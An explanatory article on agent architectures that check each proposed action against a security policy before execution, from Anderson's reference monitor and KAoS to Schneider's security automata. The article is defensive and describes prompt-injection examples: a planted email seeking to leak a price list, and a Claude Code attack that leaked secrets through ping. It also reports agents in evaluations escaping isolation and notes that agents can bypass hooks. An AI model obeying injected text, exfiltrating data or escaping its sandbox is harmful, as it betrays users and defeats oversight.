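# Vigilant agents: agent architectures whose actions are checked against a security policy before execution

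## What a vigilant agent is: deciding and enforcing as separate phases

A vigilant agent is a software agent that separates deciding on an action from carrying it out. In the deliberation phase, it reasons about a task, plans, and proposes an action. A separate enforcement phase checks the proposal against a security policy, which specifies the actions or sequences of actions the agent may take, and either releases the action or stops it. The proposal has no effect outside the agent until it is released. A security policy only limits which actions the agent may take, unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, which is a rule for choosing actions.

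Most current work on the design concerns agents built on large language models. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes such an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, where the model determines at run time which actions to take, in what order and how many. Anthropic gives the example of its Claude model filing travel receipts. Claude plans the steps (transcribing each photo, extracting the amount and vendor, categorising the expense and submitting it), works through them, and revises the plan if, say, the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Two runs of the same task may follow different paths, so nobody can approve the agent's behaviour in advance by reading through it, as they could with a fixed workflow. Checking each action as it comes up doesn't require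 knowing the whole sequence beforehand.

Developers have built versions of this architecture under many names. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) surveys several, including AgentSpec, a language for writing runtime rules; Progent, whose policies cover the names and arguments of an agent's tools; and FORGE, which keeps enforcement independent of the agent's reasoning. The term "vigilant agent" refers to the architecture, not to the systems called VIGIL. One *VIGIL* (2026) defends agents against malicious text that reaches them through their tools, and *VIGIL* (2025) monitors and repairs malfunctioning agents. Another *VIGIL* (2026) is closer to the architecture described here because it checks the behaviour of add-on "skills" against their specifications.

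### An office assistant with three rules

Suppose a firm asks an office assistant to summarise the morning's emails from suppliers and to pay an invoice for €480. One of the emails hides an instruction to send the firm's confidential price list to an outside address. The firm's policy has three rules:

- R1: confidential data never leaves the firm.
- R2: payments total at most €500 a day.
- R3: every payment eventually gets an entry in the ledger.

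A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as `pay(supplier, 480)`. An ordinary program around the model, often called the harness, reads the call and runs the tool. The enforcement phase happens after the model writes the call and before the tool runs. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, checks every proposed call at this point, executes it only if the policy allows it, and otherwise returns the refusal to the agent.

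Let τ be the trace, the ordered record of what the agent has done and received so far. Deliberation maps the trace to a proposed action, *a* = D(τ). Enforcement maps the trace and the proposal to a verdict, E(τ, *a*), which is either "allow" or "deny". If the verdict is "allow", the tool runs and returns a result *r*, and both *a* and *r* join the trace. If it is "deny", the tool does not run and only the refusal joins the trace. The agent then repeats both phases with the longer trace. Kaptein and colleagues use a more general form, in which a policy is a deterministic function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed action and the state of the organisation, and its value is a probability of violation. "Allow" and "deny" correspond to probabilities of 0 and 1. Ordinary access control, such as a list of permitted tools, is the special case in which E does not depend on τ.

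In the first example, the invoice, the trace holds the user's request and the text of the emails, and deliberation proposes `pay(supplier, 480)`. The enforcement phase then checks this action against each rule. The payment order includes an account number and an invoice number but nothing confidential, so it does not violate R1. For R2, the enforcement phase adds up the day's earlier payments, finds none, and confirms that €480 is within the €500 limit. The payment does not violate R3 either, because the ledger entry can still follow. The verdict is "allow", so the bank makes the transfer, and the receipt is added to the trace.

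If the assistant proposes another payment of €30 that afternoon, the total comes to €510 and the verdict is "deny". The same call would have gone through on a day without the invoice, so the verdict depends on the history as well as the call. It may also depend on events outside this agent's history. If a colleague's assistant draws on the same daily limit, checking R2 requires a record that both assistants share. The organisational state in the formula of Kaptein and colleagues can hold such a record.

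*Tether* (2026), another policy engine, gives an example of the same dependence. Its policy permits uploads only of files labelled Public. The first upload of a report passes. A second action then changes the report's label to Sensitive, which the system allows by default because no rule covers it. When the agent repeats the same upload command, Tether denies it. Tether also stretches the meaning of "before execution" a little, because it runs commands speculatively and commits their side effects on the environment only if the policy approves the actions Tether infers from them.

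The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow someone else's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, traces the weakness to how language models take in text. The user's request and the supplier's email reach the model as a single stream of tokens, with no built-in separation between commands and data.

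Suppose the injection works. The deliberation phase first proposes opening the price list. R1 restricts data leaving the firm, and opening the file sends nothing out, so the verdict is "allow". Deliberation then proposes emailing the price list to the outside address. The enforcement phase finds that R1 applies, because the attachment is confidential and the recipient is external. The verdict is "deny", and the message never reaches the mail server. The refusal is added to the trace and deliberation continues, perhaps with the summary or with a second attempt at the leak, which would face the same check.

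*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the candidate action is also an external email. The policy engine receives a description of the email and its provenance, the record of which sources its data came from. This record leads back to two earlier steps, and the email now carries the labels of both. The policy yields a denial, and the monitor blocks the email before it is sent. Kaptein and colleagues use a database read followed by an external email to make the general point that each step may be harmless by itself, and inspecting either one alone will not reveal the leak.

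### The reference monitor

The enforcement phase is a recent use of an old idea in computer security, the reference monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel instead assumed that the attacker was already a legitimate user who could write and run programs. The defence therefore had to be part of whatever controls the execution of programs.

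A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list is like a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) credits the concept to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

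Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, since a checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing. The system must always invoke it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson reasoned that any programs that run without the check become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and verifiable.

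Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a rudimentary reference monitor. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. He thought similar criticism applied to every commercial system of the day.

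The second requirement, which writers on agents call complete mediation, is that no action with an external effect avoids the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that needed only one gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping` without asking. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secrets such as access keys and then ping an address that contained them. Looking up the address sent the secrets to the attacker's server. The paper classes this as a failure of least privilege (the agent had more commands than it needed) and of information flow. In Anderson's terms, `ping` was also a program exempt from the check.

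### What has to be trusted

If the enforcement phase meets these requirements, the guarantee does not depend on how good the deliberation phase is. Suppose that the policy restricts only the agent's own actions, that the trace satisfies it at the start, and that E returns "allow" only when the trace extended by the proposed action would still satisfy it. Then, by induction, the trace satisfies the policy after every executed action, whatever D proposes. This property, that no executed action violates the policy, is called soundness. It covers R1 and R2, which an agent can break only by a definite action. R3 is different because no single action breaks it.

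The verdict therefore doesn't depend on why the assistant made a bad proposal. The assistant might misread €480 as €4,800, or it might obey the planted email. It might also be misaligned, meaning that training left it with aims that differ from its user's, and try to send out the price list for its own reasons. In the last two cases, the enforcement phase checks the same email with the price list attached and rejects it for the same reason. Anderson similarly used the term "malicious user" to avoid distinguishing a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies its requirements whether a prohibited action arises from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives, and OpenAI's security guidance for enterprises calls for policy controls that stay effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned.

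The guarantees still depend on certain components working correctly, which together are called the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the host operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy itself and the reference monitor. If the system tracks the flow of information, the base also includes the labels on the data and the mechanisms that update them. It generally excludes tools and their outputs, except for any tool component that takes part in enforcement. For the office assistant, the base would include the checking program, the text of R1 to R3, the record of the day's payments, and the label that marks the price list as confidential, without which the email would be sent.

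The skill checker VIGIL separates trusted from untrusted components in much the same way. It treats the agent and the code of its skills as untrusted because the agent is the component the attacker subverts. It trusts the collector that records tool calls and the solver that checks whether the record satisfies a specification written by the system's operator.

A model outside the trusted base can still harm it. The enforcement phase therefore has to withstand whatever a capable model tries, just as an operating system has to cope with any request from a hostile program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real incident in which agents in internal OpenAI evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got around their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

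The guarantee also covers only what the policy covers. If the planted email had asked the assistant to pay the €480 into the attacker's account, the transfer would have gone through without breaking any rule, because R1 to R3 don't restrict who receives a payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats whether a policy captures what its owners intended as an open research problem. It also notes that people write the policies, answer the permission prompts and program the monitors, and that they sometimes make mistakes in each of these tasks.

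### Training, prompts and logs

The more common way to make an agent safe is to train its model to behave well and resist manipulation. In the notation above, training changes D. It can make bad proposals rarer, but it doesn't stop the remaining ones from being executed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attackers have repeatedly got past model-based defences in both computer vision and language models. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. This conjecture is extrapolated from past failures and hasn't been proved, but it would be hard to refute by testing. As Anderson noted of the "tiger teams" that attacked computers to find their flaws, if a team finds nothing, the security of the system is still unknown. Training is still useful, because a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the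 other defences, and because the accuracy of the email summary depends on the model and isn't ensured by any rule in the firm's policy.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never send confidential data outside the firm", resembles R1, but it is one more input to the agent's deliberation and arrives in the same stream of text as the planted email. Kaptein and colleagues grant that such instructions make a violation less likely. The agent may still ignore or misread them, and then no mechanism stops the action. They also doubt checks that run as part of the agent's own code, since an agent that can write programs could in principle write one that bypasses them.

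Where the check runs matters as much as when it runs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which deals with coding agents, accepts that hooks (small programs that can refuse a tool call before it runs) are real controls, but objects that they sit inside the harness and so "inside the blast radius" of whatever goes wrong there. A hook that the agent can disable or edit fails Anderson's first requirement, even if it runs before every call.

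Reviewing logs has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer can be entirely independent of the agent but arrives after the fact. Errico (2026), proposing an open specification for intercepting agents' actions, argues that forensics cannot protect systems whose actions are irreversible and happen at machine speed. The firm may be able to recover a mistaken payment, but it cannot undo the disclosure of its prices to a competitor. Still, a check before execution does not replace records. *Agentic process evidence* observes that a session that never loaded the rules can still produce finished code, and that the code does not show whether the policy was in force or whether anyone checked. To find out, an outsider needs evidence from the session itself.

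## Policy-governed software agents before language models

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers used the term "software agent" for a program that worked for a person or an organisation without constant supervision, for example by filtering mail, watching stock prices or bidding in auctions. People wrote the agent's decision procedure by hand, but it could still contain bugs, and organisations had little reason to trust one another's agents. Several research groups therefore stated the limits on an agent's behaviour as explicit rules and checked its actions against them. Their designs differ in who writes the rules, what language the rules are written in, where the check takes place, and what happens when an action would break a rule.

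### Permissions and obligations in KAoS

KAoS is a set of services for managing agents that may come from different developers and run on different platforms. Researchers at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida built it with funding from NASA and DARPA, the US military's research agency. An administrator writes policies with a graphical tool and can change them while the agents are running. An authorisation policy permits or forbids a type of action, and an obligation policy requires such an action or waives that requirement. In the office example, R1 and R2 are authorisations and R3 is an obligation.

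Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, express policies in DAML, a language for writing ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define classes of things and the properties that relate them. OWL, a web standard that grew out of DAML, later replaced it. The core vocabulary of KAoS had 79 classes and 41 properties, and each application could add its own. Every policy defines a class of actions by restricting their properties, so checking an action means testing whether it belongs to the class. One example policy forbids all unencrypted communications whose sender belongs to a group called Arabello-HQ and whose destination doesn't. R1 could take the same form, with "carries confidential data" in place of "unencrypted".

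Because these classes can be broad or narrow, two administrators can unknowingly write conflicting policies. KAoS checks whether one policy permits or requires what another forbids, or requires what another waives. It uses a theorem prover, a program that derives logical consequences, to test whether the two policies' action classes overlap. If they do, KAoS uses the policies' priority numbers and update times to decide which one prevails, then narrows the other just enough to remove the overlap.

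Suppose an old policy permits all the firm's assistants to email anyone, and a new one with higher priority forbids the assistants in the accounts department to email outsiders. Each policy covers a set of pairs (sender, recipient). The old one covers All × Anyone and the new one covers Accounts × Outsiders. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves two permissions:

- (All \ Accounts) × Anyone: assistants in other departments may email anyone.
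- Accounts × (Anyone \ Outsiders): assistants in accounts may email colleagues.

These replace the old policy, and KAoS keeps a pointer to the original in case it is needed again. The method works for any number of properties. The *k*-th remaining piece covers the overlap of the two policies on the first *k* − 1 properties, the difference on the *k*-th, and the weaker policy's full range on the rest.

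KAoS enforces authorisations through enforcers, pieces of code written for particular types of action. An enforcer intercepts an attempted action, describes it in the terms of the ontology, and blocks or allows it according to the policies in force. If the description lacks a property that a policy mentions, the policy applies if it is a prohibition but not if it is a permission. An email whose attachment has no known label would therefore fall under R1. The administrator's tool offers only types of action that have an enforcer, so nobody can issue a prohibition that no code can enforce. If no policy covers an action, KAoS applies a default, which is either to permit all such actions or to forbid them all.

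Uszok and colleagues point out that a preventive mechanism cannot enforce obligations, and that a monitor can only find out afterwards whether the agent complied. If an agent has to report its status every five minutes and fails to, the monitor may try to fix the problem, or it may punish the agent by reducing its permissions or reporting it to a reputation service. The first version of KAoS could represent obligations and resolve conflicts among them, but could not yet monitor them.

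Tonti, Montanari and colleagues, in *Automated Generation of Enforcement Mechanisms for Semantically-rich Security Policies*, added the KAoS check to agents written in Java without changing the agents' code. Java's libraries already call a method named `checkPermission` before they open a file or a network connection. The researchers replaced the component that contains this method, the Security Manager, with their own version, which translates the requested permission into a description in ontology terms and sends it to KAoS. If KAoS approves, the program continues. Otherwise, an error called a security exception interrupts the operation. Authorising one file access took 130 milliseconds, compared with less than 10 for Java's own policy. Reasoning about the policy took only 10 of the 130 milliseconds, and passing the description between the two systems took most of the rest.

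Where the check ran also limited what the policies could cover. Java's virtual machine checks access to resources such as files, network connections and audio devices. If the office assistant were a Java agent, the check would detect a connection to the bank but not a payment of €480, unless programmers added an explicit check to the payment code. KAoS had no general way to force a Java program to perform a task. The obligations it could enforce were mainly notifications it could send itself, such as an email to a file's author whenever someone tried to open the file.

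### Budgets and deadlines in law-governed interaction

A check that looks only at the properties of one action cannot easily enforce R2, because R2 depends on the day's earlier payments. Uszok and colleagues listed conditional and time-dependent policies among the weak points of KAoS. In *Law-governed interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu (2000) gave each agent's check its own memory.

One design was intended for groups of agents that are built by different organisations and exchange messages under a common set of rules, the group's law. Each agent *x* has a controller, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the network and stores facts about the agent in a "control state", CSₓ. The agent cannot access this state directly. When *x* sends or receives a message, the controller computes a ruling, L(*e*, CSₓ), where L is the law and *e* is the event. The ruling is a list of operations,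 such as updating the control state or forwarding the message. If the list is empty, the controller blocks the message.

The designer of the group writes the law in a restricted form of Prolog, a logic programming language. In the paper's main example, the law limits how many queries each client may send to a database. Every client has a budget, and its controller forwards a query only if the budget is positive, then reduces it by one. Adapted to R2, the rule might look like this:

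```
sent(A, pay(P,V), bank) :- left(B)@CS, V > 0, V =< B,
                           do(dcr(left(B),V)), do(forward).
```

The term `left(B)` records how much of the day's €500 remains. When the assistant sends the €480 payment, the controller finds B = 500, lowers it to 20 and forwards the message. The later payment of €30 fails the test V ≤ B, so the ruling is empty. The condition V > 0 stops the assistant from raising its own limit with a negative payment.

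With this design, two assistants can share the limit without a shared record of payments. The firm could give one assistant a budget of €300 and the other €200, and let them transfer what they don't need. In the database example, the sender's controller deducts the amount before the receiver's controller adds it, so a transfer never increases the total. If the message can't be delivered, another rule restores the sender's budget. However, neither assistant could pay the €480 invoice until the other had transferred most of its share, even if nobody had spent anything that day.

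Minsky and Ungureanu also found a way to enforce some obligations. A ruling can impose an obligation with a deadline. If no later ruling repeals the obligation before the deadline, an event occurs at the controller, and the law specifies what the controller does next. In the database example, a client that sends no query for ten seconds loses its budget to the regulator, the agent that hands out budgets. To implement R3, the firm could have each payment impose an obligation named after its invoice, due in a day. The ledger entry would repeal the obligation. If the deadline came first, the controller could send the entry to the ledger itself or alert the accounts department. This rule is stricter than R3 because it replaces "eventually" with a fixed deadline.

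A law governs only the messages agents exchange, not what an agent does internally. Joining a group is voluntary, but a database can require its clients to join by accepting only messages sent under the law. The paper deals mainly with accidental violations. To guard against malicious ones, it calls for certified controllers and digitally signed messages, which take extra time. Minsky and Ungureanu estimated that controllers on the agents' own machines would add about 2% to the time a message takes across a wide-area network, but agents might tamper with them. They estimated that controllers on remote machines run by a trusted authority would add about 200%, compared with 100% for a single central coordinator.

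### Secrets that other agents can infer

A message can reveal a secret without stating it. If a supplier quotes €110 for a part and the assistant replies that this is 10% above the firm's confidential list price, the supplier can work out that the list price is €100. *Secure agents* (Bonatti, Kraus and Subrahmanian, 2003) defines security in a way that covers such inferences.

Bonatti and colleagues build on IMPACT, a University of Maryland platform for creating agents on top of existing software. The developer of an IMPACT agent writes rules that give each action a status: permitted, forbidden, obligatory, waived (no longer obligatory) or to be done. These rules are part of the program that chooses the agent's actions, so IMPACT by itself has no separate enforcement phase. Bonatti and colleagues add a check on what the agent tells other agents and what it does for them.

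In their running example, a tank may tell a tracking agent about its fuel but not its current location. The simplest requirement, "surface security", is that no answer contains a secret. The tracking agent might still work out the location from an old position together with the tank's speed and direction, or it might learn that the tank is low on fuel and conclude that the tank must be at the local support centre.

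A second requirement, data security, takes the recipient's knowledge into account. Let Sec be the set of facts that agent *a* wants to keep from agent *b*. Let O(*h*) be the information *b* has stored after a history *h*, and Cn(O(*h*)) everything *b* can infer from it. The secrets *b* knows are then

V(*h*) = Cn(O(*h*)) ∩ Sec.

Agent *a* is data secure if V(*h*·*e*) ⊆ V(*h*) for every answer *e* it might send and every history *h* that *b* might have had by then, so no answer gives *b* a secret it didn't already know. Neither surface security nor data security implies the other, because a surface-secure agent may let *b* infer a secret and a data-secure agent may repeat one that *b* already knows. Requiring V to be empty would be too strict, because *a* would count as insecure if a third agent had told *b* a secret, even if *a* had never sent a message.

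Action security is easier to define. It requires that the sequence of actions *a* performs for *b* not contain any sequence on a forbidden list. The list may include one sequence but not another with the same effect. For instance, a typical computer system lets a user add to someone else's mailbox through a certified mail program, but not by opening the mailbox file and writing to it.

In practice *a* doesn't know what *b* has stored or can infer, so *a*'s developer writes rules to estimate it. To be safe, the check underestimates the secrets *b* knew before an answer and overestimates those it could know afterwards. Bonatti and colleagues prove that if the estimates are in fact such bounds, an agent that passes the approximate test also satisfies the exact definition. But the test also rejects some harmless answers. For example, the tank may refuse to reveal that it is low on fuel even though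 the command centre has already told the tracking agent the tank's location. Because an agent that never answered would be secure but useless, the paper also allows partial answers and ranks possible histories by how cooperative they are.

Bonatti and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every IMPACT agent, whether the agent is secure, even if the aim is only surface security, so a check before deployment cannot always replace checks at run time. For any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, they construct an agent that simulates the machine and sends out a secret if it halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such agents are secure could therefore decide whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible. The result also holds for data security, in both its exact and approximate forms, and for action security, with a forbidden action in place of the secret.

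A run-time check avoids this difficulty because it inspects each message as the agent produces it instead of predicting the agent's behaviour. In the rule language Bonatti and colleagues propose, the approximate check is decidable. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the history and the size of a table compiled from the rules, if the conditions in the table have a bounded number of variables.

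Some agents can still be cleared in advance. Suppose the tracking agent can infer the tank's location only from fuel readings taken in the last ten minutes. If the tank sends only readings that are at least 11 minutes old, they can't reveal its location, so it needs no run-time check for this secret. It still needs the check if it may send seven-minute-old readings.

### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, applied pre-execution checks to armed robots. Their governor sits between the robot's control software and its actuators, and examines any lethal action the software proposes. It is named after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits.

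Prohibitions based on the laws of war stay in a long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory. Each rule has a description for human readers and a formula in propositional logic, which combines simple true-or-false statements. For example, one prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

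The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into statements of this kind and then evaluates the rules. It permits a lethal action only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. An obligation here is a rule of engagement that calls for force in the situation. If the governor permits the action, another procedure compares weapons and firing positions to find a combination that would neutralise the target with acceptable collateral damage. The governor can therefore modify an action as well as stop it. If the governor does not permit the action, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports the rules responsible so that the robot's planner or a human commander can choose an alternative.

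Arkin and colleagues built a prototype in simulation. They call it a major assumption of their research that a robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. If the robot mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the governor may apply every rule correctly and still permit an unlawful attack. R1 similarly depends on the price list being labeled correctly.

### Regimentation and norms

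In research on multi-agent systems, regimentation means making a rule impossible to violate. The alternative is a norm that agents can break, usually with some penalty if they do. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits the distinction to Jones and Sergot and compares a rule that nobody can break to a physical law, such as the conservation of energy. For example, a bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the balance. The rule against writing such cheques therefore depends on the customer choosing to comply.

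In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre discuss the trade-offs between regimentation and penalties. Regimentation is commonly thought to make a system more predictable but less flexible and less efficient. Rule writers also make mistakes and can't foresee every situation, which is a reason to leave agents some room to deviate. Some rules can't be regimented at all, such as a library's rule that readers return books within two weeks. If penalties are too high, however, an agent that has already broken a norm has little reason to obey it afterwards.

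Grossi and colleagues also propose a compromise: the system lets an action happen, checks the result and undoes it if it breaks a rule. If a rule forbids throwing a six, for example, the system could only prevent sixes in advance by forbidding throws altogether, but with a later check it can undo just the sixes. Tether's speculative execution of commands is similar. Undoing an action works for a database update but not for an email that has already reached a competitor.

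The choice between these methods also depends on what the agents can understand. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents that are unaware of norms, which an outside mechanism may regiment, from norm-aware agents, which weigh their goals against the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Some agents can also help to revise the norms by reasoning about the values behind them. The APIA architecture takes policies written in the language AOPL into account during planning. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) treats some violations as evidence that a norm needs reform. The system it describes punishes these violations and logs them for use in reforming the norm, but it punishes "trolls" without giving them a say in reform.

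For rules like R1 and R2, a vigilant agent is at the regimentation end of this scale, since it can propose a violation but not carry it out. A penalty would be a poor substitute because it would come after the leak and might not affect a model that is following a planted instruction. R3 is more like the library's rule, because refusing an action cannot make the assistant write a ledger entry. To enforce R3, the firm needs something like Minsky and Ungureanu's deadlines, or a person who follows up on missing entries.

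### Assumptions that language models break

All of these designs rely on a fixed vocabulary of actions. KAoS can govern an action only if the action has a class in the ontology and an enforcer, and the laws of Minsky and Ungureanu name the types of message they apply to. IMPACT agents call predefined functions, and the ethical governor's rules use a set list of statements. This approach still works for a language model that acts through a few well-defined tools, since `pay(supplier, 480)` has a name and arguments much like a message in law-governed interaction. It works less well when the model can write and run programs. There are too many possible shell commands to list, and it may be hard to tell what a command will do from its name. For example, `ping` was used to leak secrets from Claude Code.

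Text causes a similar problem even when the list of actions is short. Sending an email is a single type of action, but whether it violates R1 depends on what the email says. Uszok and colleagues recognised that message content could be very diverse and hard to describe. KAoS left the checking of content to matching programs that developers could add for particular properties. A language model can reveal the contents of a price list in new words each time, without attaching the file or copying a line from it.

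The older systems also relied on people to write the rules by hand in a formal notation or build them from menus, usually with a particular application in mind. *Secure agents* even requires the developer to specify which inferences the other agent might draw. That is feasible for a tracking agent dealing with fuel levels and positions, but much harder for a supplier who can consult a language model. An office assistant that accepts any request in ordinary language will also meet situations its policy writer never considered. The firm's own rules are likely to be sentences such as R1, and someone has to decide what "confidential" covers before a program can check it.

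Finally, KAoS policies often depend on which agent is acting and which groups it belongs to. This makes sense if an agent's program stays the same while it runs, because an administrator can then decide how far to trust it. Reading a message wouldn't normally give a hand-written agent new goals. But the office assistant may start acting for the attacker after it reads the planted email, even though its identity and permissions stay the same.

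## What checking before execution can and cannot guarantee

A planted email can change what the assistant tries to do, so a useful guarantee has to hold for every sequence of proposed actions, including sequences that no sensible assistant would produce. Soundness is such a guarantee. The architecture also aims for permissiveness and progress. Permissiveness is the degree to which the check lets through actions that the policy allows, so a fully permissive check blocks only violations. Progress means that the agent still completes its task.

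Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that denied every action would be sound. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, call enforcement "conservative" if it guarantees only soundness. They also ask for transparency, which means the mechanism must preserve the meaning of any execution that already obeys the policy.

Even a sound and fully permissive check doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task. Suppose the assistant pays a €30 bill in the morning and then proposes paying the €480 invoice. The total would be €510, so the verdict is "deny". Both verdicts are correct, but the invoice stays unpaid. *Trident* (2026), a security architecture for agents, formally defines permission and completion separately. Its policies allow a set of finite action sequences, and a separate set of "accepting" states marks the completion of the task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026),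 a survey, finds that no current system reliably extends the safety of single actions to the safe completion of whole tasks at scale.

A check that blocks too many actions makes tasks harder to complete. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a small agent through 949 episodes without a check and then again with a language model judging each call. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Accurate checks can have the opposite effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that short Python checks on tool arguments and database records can raise task success by stopping errors that would silently corrupt the records and make the task unrecoverable. For instance, if the assistant misreads the invoice and proposes to pay €4,800, a denial gives it a chance to reread the invoice and pay the correct €480.

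### Proving soundness

Writing out the full induction argument for soundness shows which premises it depends on. Let P be the set of traces that the policy allows, and let τ·*a* be the trace τ extended by the action *a*. Let τ₀ be the trace when the agent starts and τₙ the trace after *n* rounds of deliberation and enforcement. The claim is that τₙ is in P for every *n*.

The starting trace τ₀ is in P by assumption. Now suppose that τₙ is in P and that deliberation proposes *a*. There are two cases:

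- If the verdict is "deny", the tool doesn't run and only the refusal joins the trace. The policy doesn't restrict refusals, so τₙ₊₁ is in P.
- If the verdict is "allow", then τₙ·*a* is in P, because the enforcement phase allows an action only on that condition. The tool runs and its result *r* joins the trace. The policy doesn't restrict results either, so τₙ₊₁ = τₙ·*a*·*r* is in P.

By induction, every τₙ is in P. The proof assumes nothing about deliberation except that it supplies *a*, so the result does not depend on deliberation being trustworthy.

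The proof relies on several premises, and soundness can fail if any of them is false:

- The trace obeys the policy at the start. If someone has already paid out €510 that day, no later verdict can repair this.
- Every action with an external effect goes through the check (complete mediation).
- The record that the enforcement phase reads is accurate. If it lacks the morning's payment, the running total is wrong.
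- The verdict is correct for the recorded trace, and the tool executes exactly the action that the enforcement phase checked.
- No other relevant action happens between the verdict and the execution. Otherwise, two assistants that share the €500 limit could each propose €300, and both would pass against a total of zero.
- A denied action really doesn't happen.
- The agent can't alter the checking program, the policy or the record.
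- Only the agent's own actions can violate the policy. A rule such as "the assistant never receives malicious email" would fail this premise, because other people decide what arrives.

A similar argument establishes permissiveness, meaning that the enforcement phase never refuses an agent whose proposals stay within the policy. This holds if the phase allows *a* whenever τ·*a* is in P, and if every prefix of a trace in P is also in P. Neither argument covers an action's effects outside the trace, which require a separate proof.

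### Which policies a monitor can enforce

The proof assumes that a single action can be judged by checking whether the extended trace is still in P. Some policies have no useful check of this kind, and *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which ones. The paper considers mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if its next step would violate the policy. These mechanisms can't predict future steps or examine other ways the program might have run, so compilers that analyse a whole program in advance are excluded.

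Schneider allows a security policy to be any condition on the set of a program's possible executions, and then derives three requirements that a policy must meet for a monitor of this kind to enforce it:

1. The policy judges each execution by itself. In symbols, a set of executions Π satisfies the policy exactly if p(σ) is true for every execution σ in Π, where p is a test on single executions.
2. If p rejects a finite execution, it also rejects every continuation of it. A monitor can't let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop first.
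3. If p rejects an execution, it already rejects some finite beginning of it. Otherwise, the monitor would never have a moment at which to intervene.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation appears at a definite point in the trace, and nothing afterwards can undo it. R2 is a safety property because it is violated at the particular payment that takes the total past €500. Some information-flow requirements fail the first condition because no single trace can show a violation, and an observer would have to compare two runs. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove this for rules about the purpose of a disclosure.

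Schneider's result gives an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, since a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Ray gives an exact condition for checks on tool calls. Such a check can be both sound and transparent for a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the check can recognise which finite traces are still acceptable. The theorem assumes that the check receives correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data.

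Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors running together enforce all their policies if any one of them can stop an action. The firm can therefore write R1 and R2 as separate checks, perhaps in different components, and deny an action if either check fails.

### An automaton for the daily limit

Schneider specifies enforceable policies with security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more initial states, a set of input symbols and a transition function. Each step the program is about to take supplies an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for this symbol from its current state, the step goes ahead and the automaton updates its state. If it has none, the monitor terminates the program.

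One of Schneider's example automata forbids sending messages after reading a file. Reading a file moves it from the state "no file read" to its only other state, "file read", which has no transition for sending. In the office, a similar automaton could block all outgoing email once the assistant had opened the price list. That would prevent the leak but also block a harmless reply to a supplier, so it is stricter than R1.

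For R2, the state is the amount spent so far that day. In a notation close to Schneider's, where the condition on the left must hold for the update on the right to take place, the automaton is:

```
initially:                                 spent = 0

pay(p, v), v > 0 and spent + v <= 500  ->  spent := spent + v
new_day                                ->  spent := 0
any other action                       ->  no change
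```

"Any other action" means any action that isn't a payment. A payment that would exceed the limit matches none of the three lines, so the automaton has no transition for it. Here is how it handles some proposals:

| Proposal | Spent before | Verdict | Spent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €480 | €0 | allow | €480 |
| Pay €30 | €480 | deny, since 510 > 500 | €480 |
| Pay €20 | €480 | allow | €500 |
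| Pay €30, next day | €0 | allow | €30 |

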